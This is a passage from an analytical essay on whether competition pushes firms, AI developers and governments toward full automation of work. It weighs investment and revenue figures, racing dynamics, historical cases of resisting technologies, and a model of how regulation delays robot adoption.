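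Beraja and Zorzi (2025) start instead from the fact that many displaced workers cannot borrow. An accountant might need two years to retrain as an electrician, after which she would earn as much as before. If a bank lent her money against her future wages, she could spread the loss over the rest of her career. Banks rarely do this, so she has to cut her spending drastically while she retrains. Her former employer has no reason to take this hardship into account. Slower automation would help because fewer people would go through it at the same time.

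The three arguments lead to different predictions. A monopolist would avoid the layoff trap but could still install so-so machines, replace well-paid workers or ignore the accountant's two bad years. Better access to loans would solve much of the problem Beraja and Zorzi describe, but it wouldn't make a so-so machine more productive. The layoff trap can persist even if everyone can borrow, as long as displaced workers end up spending less.

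The two cases also differ in who would want limits on automation. In the layoff trap, owners would earn more if all firms automated less, so they should welcome a rule that bound their rivals too. The owner of the factory that replaces its machinist has no such reason to accept limits, because the factory profits from replacing her even though the economy as a whole loses.

### Why companies say they are cutting jobs

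In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of them unnecessary, and predicted that most other companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see this as a sign that firms are knowingly heading towards more automation than is good for them.

But Dorsey may have had other reasons for the cut, which Gies College of Business' *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (2026) puts at 40%. In it, Robert Brunner, the school's chief disruption officer, argues that many companies hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting the mistake. He cites an executive who told the Wall Street Journal that AI had provided "air cover" for cuts that were coming anyway. Blaming AI lets a chief executive sound forward-looking instead of having to explain over-hiring. Dorsey's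 statement is therefore weak evidence of what AI could do at Block. Better evidence would be whether the company kept up its output with the smaller staff, and whether it later rehired people for the same work.

Companies can also lay people off to pay for AI without AI taking over their work. Workman (2026), in *The AI layoff panic is built on a false premise*, notes that Meta announced 8,000 layoffs in the same week that Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 8,750 American employees, while both companies were investing record sums in AI infrastructure. If Meta dismisses an engineer to help pay for a data centre, AI has contributed to her losing her job, even if no machine can do her work. The money that paid her wages now goes to chip makers and builders, so her case is closer to the investment story, in which spending moves elsewhere, than to the layoff trap, in which some of it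 disappears.

American employers cited AI in roughly 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in 2025, or about 5%. The blog post *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed*, from Planet Earth and Beyond, relays a finding by the consultancy Oxford Economics that firms don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. One possible reason, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, is that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

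The 5% could be too high if companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs. It could also be too low, because a firm that stops replacing people who leave can automate a department over several years without announcing any layoffs. The trap can exist even if companies misstate the reason for layoffs, since displaced workers spend less either way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking instead for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, because a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. However, a recession or a price war could produce the same pattern, and they say displacement is not yet large enough for their mechanism to show.

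## What drives investors, AI companies and governments toward automating all work?

A firm that automates its bookkeeping buys software that someone else developed, so whether AI will one day do the rest of the firm's work depends on AI companies, their investors and governments. Russell told the Senate that the potential economic value of human-level AI was already attracting massive investment, and that more would probably follow as the technology came closer.

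Discounting explains part of this magnet effect. At a rate of 5%, the gain Russell estimates is worth 63% more today if it starts in ten years than if it starts in 20. Investors in risky technology want higher returns, and at 15%, starting ten years sooner makes the gain worth about four times as much. An investor who comes to think success is twice as likely should also be willing to pay about twice as much for a share of the gain.

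### Investment, revenue and valuations

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), which uses a slightly lower count, gives a nine-month total of $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations.

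Spending on AI has grown as the technology has improved, but it might have grown even if nobody hoped for human-level AI. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and the company says it can't meet demand for its data centres, so it would have reason to build more just to serve existing customers.

Shareholders have also become warier. The four companies lost about 900 billion dollars in market value after they published their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon had all spent more cash than they took in. Alphabet now plans to raise 85 billion dollars by selling shares, and Meta is looking for 95 billion.

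The companies that develop the leading models have less reliable figures. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, but US rules require an independent audit of only the yearly accounts in such a filing, not the quarterly ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the yearly figures, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the latest quarter. OpenAI is still private. Its revenue figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its loss figure comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

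| | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | 4.6 | Audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | Company-stated, unaudited |
| Anthropic's operating loss, same quarter | 0.6 | Company-stated, unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, same quarter | about 10 | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, same quarter | 10.9 | Press report, no source named |
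| Anthropic's value at its offer price | about 1,500 | Price investors paid, counting all promised shares |
| OpenAI's value, November 2026 | 1,250 | Confirmed by its finance chief |
| Four technology companies' investment, same quarter | about 210 | Company-stated, unaudited |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, less than the $2 trillion investors had discussed in early October. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors are still paying enormous sums, but the amount they will pay fell as well as rose over a few months when AI kept improving.

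### How much revenue would repay the investment?

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about 27 billion dollars in the third quarter, which is 108 billion a year at the same pace. The start-up Mechanize puts the world's wage bill at 60 trillion dollars, so their revenue equals

108 ÷ 60,000 = 0.0018, or 0.18% of all wages.

The 60 trillion dollar figure is plausible. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts last year's world GDP at 118 trillion dollars, and if half of that goes to workers, the wage bill is 59 trillion. The 0.18% figure is less exact, because the two companies count revenue differently and Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI. Even if those others earned as much as these two combined, the total would be below half a percent.

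The revenue needed to repay the investment depends on how long the equipment lasts. Suppose it lasts five years, investors want a return of 10% a year, and half of all revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. Each dollar invested then has to produce about 53 cents of revenue a year. The 730 billion dollars planned for 2026 would require 385 billion a year in revenue for five years. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that such investment could reach 1,163 billion dollars in 2027, which would require another 614 billion a year.

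The total is about a trillion dollars a year, or 1.7% of the world's wages and nine times the current combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. The estimate is rough because, for example, Amazon also builds warehouses, and buildings last longer than chips. But the cloud companies' rising revenue doesn't close the gap by itself. When Anthropic rents servers from Google, Google records a sale, but in the long run the money has to come from Anthropic's customers.

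Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Nearly $450 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, while the company's annualized revenue is $68 billion. It had $132 billion in cash before the share sale, so it can make these payments for a while, but it needs to keep growing.

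Investors who bought Anthropic's shares also need its revenue to grow quickly. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the return for an investor who buys in at a valuation of $2 trillion, assuming that after next year Anthropic grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is $82 billion, the investor earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a US government bond pays. If it is $193 billion, the investor earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Both revenue figures are consistent with some part of the company's short record.

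### Selling replacements and selling tools

If an employee costs $100,000 a year and a tool makes her 35% more productive, her employer should be willing to pay up to $35,000 a year for the tool, but up to $100,000 a year for software that could replace her. The number of staff also limits how many tools the seller can supply, but not how many artificial workers. A tool that tripled her output would be worth more than a replacement, but only if the employer had a use for three times as much work. Competition between sellers would lower both prices.

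Mechanize is trying to make AI replacements for workers possible. Its founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), explain in *How to fully automate software engineering* that current models lack practice at whole jobs. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. A model that always fails learns nothing, so developers would first train it on records of professionals doing the job. They would then let it practise in a simulated workplace with colleagues, software and interruptions.

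Building such a workplace is hard. In 2025, many simulations had no internet access, and few let several AI systems work together. Scoring the AI's work is also hard. A computer can easily check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether other engineers can maintain it in three years or whether it does what a customer vaguely wanted. Without scores for these things, AI may remain a tool that saves engineers time.

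According to Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the founders of Mechanize did not expect in 2025 to see an AI remote worker able to do everything until between 2040 and 2045. Their backers included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the Google scientist Jeff Dean. Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns for limits on AI, agreed in his reply to the launch that automating most human labour was a giant prize, and said this was why many of the world's biggest companies were already pursuing it. He expected it to leave most people worse off.

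AI companies probably earn most of their money today by assisting people, though their reported revenue doesn't separate assistance from automation. Half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026). In its filing, Anthropic valued the world's knowledge work at over $40 trillion a year, but described its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Analysts called an earlier estimate of $30 trillion as much marketing as mathematics (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*). Cabot Wealth found the customer results in Anthropic's filing impressive in software and the life sciences but weak elsewhere.

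AI tools that help workers without replacing them could be enough to repay the investment. If they made $40 trillion of knowledge work 10% more productive, they would add $4 trillion a year, and AI companies and their suppliers would need to keep only a quarter of that. But AI's gains so far are far below 10%. Korinek and colleagues estimate that it has raised US productivity by less than half a percent in total.

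Investors therefore don't need full automation to get their money back, but AI companies have little reason to stop at selling AI that only assists workers. Anthropic charges most customers by how much they use its models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If a customer goes from using AI to help its analysts to using it to replace them, it will probably use more AI, and Anthropic's revenue will rise even if its products and prices stay the same.

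### The race among developers

A company that wanted to slow down would have to worry about its rivals. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell testified before the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, had told him they were in a race they couldn't pull out of. This is Russell's account of a private conversation, but Anthropic's behaviour fits it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company won't slow down alone and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

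In a simple example, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both continue, each expects half the prize, and there is a 10% risk of a catastrophe in which they lose everything. If one stops, its expected share falls to 10, but the risk falls only to 8% because the other continues. Continuing therefore gains a company about 36 and adds two percentage points of risk. Stopping alone is worthwhile only if the company considers a catastrophe at least about 18 times as bad as the whole prize is good. If both stopped and the risk fell to 2%, both would be better off than if both continued, even if neither cared about catastrophe beyond losing the prize.

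The example assumes that a company that stops would lose most of its market share, which is less certain than developers tend to suggest. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then recovered with new models and large price cuts. Over the same period, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to 47%. Customers can switch quickly, but they can also switch back, so a company that delays briefly may lose some revenue and still be able to compete. The belief that rivals would continue anyway is also convenient for people who want to continue themselves.

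On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders hold just over half the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can't force the company to hurry. But its contracts might, because about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year, roughly its yearly revenue at the present pace, and a long pause would make them harder to pay.

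### The race among states

A government may want automation for growth, tax revenue and military strength. If two countries start at the same size and one grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 2%, the first will be 79% larger after 20 years. It could then spend 79% more on its armed forces than the other country while spending the same share of its income.

Tax revenue is a weaker motive for governments than it looks, because most countries tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers, and taxes wages at 30% and other income at 15%. It collects 24. If automation raises income to 150 and cuts workers' share to 30%, it collects about 29, so revenue rises much less than income does. If income rises only to 110 with the same cut in workers' share, revenue falls to about 21, while more people may need support.

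Official statements in the United States and China combine competition with reassurance about jobs. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It also promised that AI would complement American workers instead of replacing them. In its AI Plus guidelines of August 2025, China's State Council set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. It also told officials to assess the risks to employment and favour innovation that creates jobs. Neither government has made full automation its goal, but China's adoption target is far more precise than its commitment on jobs.

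The United States also tries to slow China by banning the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although those companies can still use such chips remotely in data centres abroad, according to LaC News24. These controls may delay automation in China, but not in the United States. Other governments are buying shares in American AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, was among the investors when OpenAI raised 11 billion dollars on 6 November 2026.

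But governments and AI companies do not always want the same thing. In October, Anthropic listed its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

The pressure on states also differs from the pressure on firms. A firm with much higher costs than its rivals goes bankrupt, but countries have survived decades of slow growth. Falling behind militarily is more dangerous than growing slowly, but military competition mainly concerns weapons, computing, cyberattacks and the factories that support them. A government could automate all of these and still reserve nursing or childcare for people. Competition between states is therefore a stronger reason to develop advanced AI than to use it in every job.

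### Will firms and states need people less?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this competition could slowly deprive people of influence, even if no AI rebels. Firms and states serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Bus drivers, for example, can seek better pay by striking as well as by voting. Once buses drive themselves, the drivers can still vote, but they can no longer stop the service by striking.

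Each decision to replace people with machines may be reasonable on its own. A city that kept its drivers would have more expensive buses than its neighbours, and an army that insisted on human pilots might lose to one that didn't. But as firms and states come to rely on machines for income and security, they have less to lose by ignoring people's wishes. Kulveit and colleagues add that power in one area spreads to others. Companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby for favourable laws, and AI-produced media can influence what voters want. By the time people noticed their loss of influence, they might have too little left to reverse it.

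Kulveit applied the argument to Mechanize when it launched. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he compared pursuing full automation as soon as possible without first solving this problem to pursuing superintelligence without a plan to control it.

Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when governments depend less on their people's labour, because they can live off oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries which depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive when a government doesn't rely on workers for revenue, but even Norway still needed people to run its hospitals and serve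 in its army.

Pensioners are another counterexample, since few of them work but governments still court them. They have votes, savings and a legal right to their pensions. But they also have children and former colleagues who work, and nobody has seen a society in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position. People might also protect their interests by having capable AI systems act for them, as rich people now use lawyers, though how well this worked would depend on who owned the best systems.

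Some people would accept the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues predict. Mowshowitz writes that in an interview, two of Mechanize's founders seemed happy to hand control of almost all real resources to AI. This is a disagreement about whether the outcome would be good, and it doesn't affect whether the prediction is correct. The prediction is hard to test yet, because workers still receive more than half of US business income, and firms and governments still depend on them.

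### What could weaken the momentum?

Disappointing returns could quickly reduce investment. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Its annualized revenue stayed at about 50 billion dollars from the end of September to the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Earlier reports put annualized revenue at about 70 billion, but Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) attributes part of the difference to accounting, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI lost 20 billion dollars of business.

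If investors became unwilling to keep waiting for returns, companies with large fixed commitments would be in financial trouble first. Their data centres and models would still exist, though, and new owners could buy them cheaply and charge less for AI services. A crash could therefore delay the development of human-level AI while making existing AI cheaper for employers to adopt.

Shortages of chips and power are already slowing construction slightly. Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by 5 billion dollars because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. OpenAI's current and planned commitments to Nvidia total about 12 gigawatts of computing capacity, which would need the output of roughly twelve large nuclear reactors. Power stations and grid connections can take many years to build. But shortages also raise prices, which gives suppliers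 a reason to expand, so shortages are more likely to delay automation than to end it.

Public opposition could do more, because voters can change the law. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. Some people have already acted on such concerns by opposing local data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated in 2025 that opponents had blocked or delayed 64 billion dollars' worth of projects in America. That is less than a tenth of what four companies plan to invest in 2026, and companies can often build in another county if one turns them down.

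## Is full automation inevitable once it is possible?

A data centre that one county turns away may simply go up in another, and the founders of Mechanize think all resistance to automation works like this. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only slow the water down. The argument has four premises:

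1. A technology appears soon after the things it depends on exist, whoever happens to invent it.
2. Societies that face similar problems arrive at similar technologies, even without contact.
3. Humanity cannot forgo a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage.
4. AI that replaces workers gives such an advantage over AI that only assists them.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that machines will eventually do virtually every job, and that the only choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They also think it would be good, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A company that sells automation benefits if people believe that resistance is pointless, but its argument could still be right. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but deny that anyone can stop it.

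### Inventing a technology and using it

Barnett and colleagues give good evidence that inventions don't depend on particular inventors. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method of extracting aluminium that smelters still use. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's model GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

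So if one AI company refused to build human-level AI, another probably would. But these cases don't show what happens when a society opposes an invention, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminium or the telephone.

Other inventions came surprisingly late. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives older examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle was invented in 1733, and for centuries nobody in England pursued mechanical sawmills because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. People are less likely to overlook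 AI, because companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

Barnett and colleagues compare Spain with the Aztec empire, which Cortés reached in 1519, to show that societies converge. The two civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax collectors. But societies that know the same technology can use it very differently. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but had no carts, presumably because they had no animals to pull them. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while its neighbour Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987.

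The economist Matt Clancy describes how technologies can gain an early lead by accident and keep it because success attracts more investment. He also considers the opposite possibility, that only a small part of what people could invent is useful, so different lines of research arrive at the same technologies. Even then, two countries could both know how to build a machine that nurses patients while only one lets hospitals use it.

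### What happened when people resisted a technology

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power is an unfair test of whether people can control technology, because a country that rejects it can burn coal or gas instead. They prefer to look at technologies with no substitute, and in most of their examples restraint failed.

Other writers have collected cases in which people successfully held back a technology. Grace lists valuable technologies that people slowed down for reasons of safety or ethics. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, estimates what people gave up in three cases. Maas lists about 160 possible cases, but says many need much more analysis. The table below combines some of these cases with those of Barnett and colleagues, who are the source for what happened with printing, machinery exports and encryption.

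| Technology | Substitute | What adopters or society stood to gain | Outcome of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press, 15th and 16th centuries | Copying by hand, much slower | Cheap books and pamphlets | Licensing and censorship failed to curb the growth of Protestantism |
| Industrial machinery, early 19th century | Handwork, much dearer | Cheap manufactured goods | Smugglers got designs past Britain's export ban, and industries grew abroad |
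| Strong encryption, 1990s | Weaker encryption | Secure messages and payments | US controls collapsed within five years |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1945 | Ordinary weapons, or an ally with nuclear ones | Very large military power | Most of 31 to 38 national programmes ended without a weapon; nine states are armed |
| Nuclear power, since 1964 | Coal, gas and hydropower | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Decades of restraint in some countries |
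| Human cloning, since the 1990s | Ordinary reproduction | Little for decades | About 30 years so far |
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately), since 1974 | Cutting emissions | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About 50 years so far |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines, since 1974 | Ordinary trials, which take longer | Trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Such trials are still rare |
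| Firearms in Japan, 17th to 19th centuries | Swords and bows | Military power | About 250 years |

The printing press, machinery exports and encryption support Barnett and colleagues' argument less than they seem to. In each case, a government wanted the technology but also wanted to control what others did with it. Catholic monarchs licensed printers, Britain used the machines it tried to keep from foreigners, and the American government used strong encryption itself. These governments' failures suggest that no country could keep human-level AI to itself for long, especially once there is a finished model to copy, but they are little evidence about whether a society could decide to do without it.

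Nuclear weapons are a better test, because they give a huge advantage that no conventional weapon can match. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built and kept them despite international efforts, while Maas stresses that most of the programmes governments started or considered never produced weapons. Both are right. Many of the countries that gave up had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so they lost less by stopping than the weapons' power suggests. If human-level AI followed this pattern, a few states would certainly have it, and most others might forgo it if somebody guaranteed their security and they accepted being poorer.

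Restraint on nuclear power has lasted longer and cost more than one might expect. A plan for a power station at Bodega Bay, California, fell through in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules have made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity lowered the cost of new plants by the same percentage. After that, companies built fewer plants and learned less from building them, so nuclear power stayed expensive and was easier to reject.

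Barnett and colleagues are right that countries could reject nuclear power because they had coal and gas. But human-level AI also has a substitute, because people can do the jobs that it does by definition. How much a country loses by refusing it depends on how much cheaper the machines are than people and how many more of them there could be. If a machine worker costs slightly less than a person, the country loses about as much as it would by burning gas instead of uranium. It loses far more if the machine costs a hundredth as much as a person.

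The geoengineering and vaccine cases involve trillions of dollars, but nobody could have collected most of that money. Pfizer would have saved many lives by infecting volunteers to get its COVID-19 vaccine approved sooner, but it might have earned little more and would have risked its standing with doctors and regulators. A regulator also gets the blame if a trial it approved kills somebody, but little credit if the trial saves thousands. AI Impacts's biggest doubt about its own cases is over who could have collected the gains. An employer who replaces workers with machines, by contrast, keeps the savings at least until competitors do the same.

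Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that a country which cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for any benefit, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. This is reasonable, but it shows how much their argument depends on the words "quick" and "overwhelming". Every long refusal in the table has a similar explanation. Nuclear power had substitutes, cloning was slow to bring benefits, and nobody could have kept the gains from geoengineering for themselves.

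Another explanation for Japan's restraint in firearms is its lack of rivals. Japan was at peace and had little contact with foreign armies, and after American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed within a few decades. The Tokugawa shoguns mainly restricted the making of guns, and many villages kept some, so Maas overstates the policy by calling it a ban.

There is no clear case in which people refused a technology for long when it offered quick, large and private gains, had no good substitute, and was available to dangerous rivals. This supports Barnett and colleagues. However, nuclear weapons are the only example that comes close to clearly supporting their view, and a rule about all technologies shouldn't rest on one example.

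Nobody can say how often restraint works, because each side chose cases that support its view. Maas adds that technologies nobody built are easy to forget, so historians probably undercount cases where restraint worked. But some of his cases may not be examples of restraint. For example, he attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, though poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Maas doesn't think history offers a reliable plan for restraining AI. Past projects were easier to abandon when they earned nothing until they were finished, or when a single institution controlled them, and neither is true of AI.

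### Rulers who protected old trades

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey has studied a closer precedent, the long period when European rulers blocked machines that threatened craftsmen's jobs. In Aviva Investors' interview *The technology trap* (2019), he says the craft guilds had strong political influence and monarchs usually sided with them against inventors. Rulers also had reason to fear unrest among people who had lost their trades. Austria's Francis I kept factories out of Vienna and blocked imports of new technology, according to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's book. These machines replaced workers and made money for their owners, so this precedent doesn't have the weakness of the geoengineering case.

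The best-known story of resistance to automation is less clear than people often make it. In 1589, the clergyman William Lee invented a knitting machine, the stocking frame, and asked Elizabeth I for a patent. Frey and Osborne, in *Technology at Work*, quote her as refusing because the machine would ruin her poor subjects, and add that opposition from the guilds then forced Lee out of England. Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) traces the quotation to an 1831 book by a trade union leader.

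Even in that book, Elizabeth refuses Lee money and a monopoly but doesn't ban the machine. Parliament was already angry about royal monopolies, and the queen was disappointed that the machine made woollen stockings instead of silk ones. Lee needed another seven or eight years to make it knit silk. He later moved to France, where a minister had offered him support, and died there in 1610. Machine knitting was established by the 1620s. Royal disapproval may therefore have delayed it by a few decades, though some of the delay came from the machine's technical limits.

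Britain's government eventually changed sides and supported mechanised factories against the workers who opposed them. Tech-Human's *The Technology Trap*, another summary of Frey's book, explains that trade competition gave it a reason to do so. Machines could give foreign rivals an advantage. Around 1670, weavers in Basel reconstructed a Dutch loom that wove several ribbons at once, which finally put them ahead of their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. By 1812, Parliament had made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking frame, as Atlas Obscura reports, and courts sent dozens of machine breakers to the gallows.

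Those protesters, the Luddites, had good reason to object. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) cites estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and real wages by only 14%. People also worked about 20% longer, so their hourly pay fell by roughly 5%. The losses were much worse for hand-loom weavers, whose incomes collapsed.

Workers today have more political power than the Luddites, most of whom could not vote. Frey (2019) thinks they might use it to block technology (*The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*). In a 2017 Pew survey, 85% of Americans favoured limiting machines to dangerous jobs. A *Book review* of *The Technology Trap* is more sceptical, arguing that guilds and unions have lost much of their power and that governments now put international competitiveness first.

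Angry workers may also vote for something other than limits on machines. Frey and colleagues found that Donald Trump gained more votes in 2016 in places where employers had installed more robots. They calculate that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if the use of robots had not increased in the years just before. But Trump's campaign focused on trade and immigration, not robots.

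### How big is the advantage of replacing people?

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms to explain why they expect AI to replace workers rather than assist them. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room. If a robot can clean a room alone, a company can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once without hiring anybody. They think the same applies to virtually every job, so they expect AI tools that assist workers to be temporary.

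Tools can save most of the labour without full automation. City Journal's critical review of Frey's book mentions the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, with which three people could do work that had previously taken 24. If everyone earned the same, the gig mill would save its owner 21 wages. A fully automatic mill would then save the remaining three, a seventh as much.

The last three workers matter more to a whole economy, because they limit how much cloth it can make. But no single mill owner collects the gain from removing that limit, so the gain gives governments more reason than firms to want full automation.

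It is also unclear how quickly the advantage would grow. In the RAND study that compared AI agents with AI tools, the median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, a country with agents would be about 13% richer than a similar country with only tools after five years, and about two thirds richer after twenty. The country with only tools would be strongly tempted to adopt agents, and the gap could become a military danger, but voters might tolerate it for a decade or two. They would find it much harder to accept if growth became explosive, as it did in a minority of the study's runs.

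### The argument from rising wages

Trammell and Korinek make a separate argument that doesn't rely on past technologies or competition between countries. Suppose machines can do all work, but a machine that replaces one worker is extremely expensive. If wages keep rising and the machine's price stays the same, buying it will eventually be profitable, even if nobody improves it.

In their model, people can use capital as equipment, which helps workers, or as robots, which replace them. Output is

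Y = A(zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1 − α).

K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The share of capital used as equipment is z. One unit of capital in robots does the work of θ people, so replacing one worker takes 1/θ units of capital. Before there are any robots, capital's share of income is α, which we can take to be one third.

At first, all capital is equipment. If somebody turns one unit of it into robots, the economy loses what that equipment produced, which is αY/K. It gains the output of θ more workers, which is θ(1 − α)Y/L. The gain exceeds the loss once

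K/L > α/((1 − α)θ).

For example, suppose a country has $200,000 of capital for each worker and produces $60,000 a year per worker. The worker earns $40,000 and the equipment earns $20,000, a return of 10%. A robot that costs $500,000 would have to earn $50,000 a year to match that return, but it replaces one worker, whose wage is only $40,000, so nobody builds it. If capital per worker and wages both grow by 2% a year, the wage reaches $50,000 after about 11 years, and from then on robots are worth building.

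Now suppose a tax or regulation raises the cost of the robot by half, to $750,000. Robots then don't pay until the wage reaches $75,000, which takes about 20 years longer. The delay is much shorter if robots are getting cheaper at the same time. If their cost halves every year, the same measure delays the threshold by only about seven months. In general, if the measure multiplies the cost by m, capital per worker grows at a rate g, and robot costs fall by a fraction d each year, the delay in years is

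ln m / ln((1 + g)/(1 − d)).

| What the measure does to the cost of a robot | Robot costs otherwise constant | Falling 10% a year | Halving every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by half | 20 years | 3.2 years | 7 months |
| Doubles it | 35 years | 5.5 years | 12 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 116 years | 18 years | 3.2 years |

Raising the cost of automation could delay it much longer for physical work than for office work. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI work fell by about 90% in a single year. If that continued, a measure that raised the cost by half would delay office automation by about two months. The same measure could delay the automation of nursing or plumbing by years, because robots also need motors, batteries and metal, which are unlikely to get cheaper nearly as fast.

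The calculation assumes that a measure doesn't affect how quickly robot costs fall. Nuclear power suggests that it might, since companies that build fewer machines also learn less about building them cheaply. If a measure cut robot sales so much that costs fell by 10% a year instead of halving, the delay would be much longer than the seven months in the table. A small country could not achieve this alone, because sales elsewhere would still make the robots it imports cheaper.

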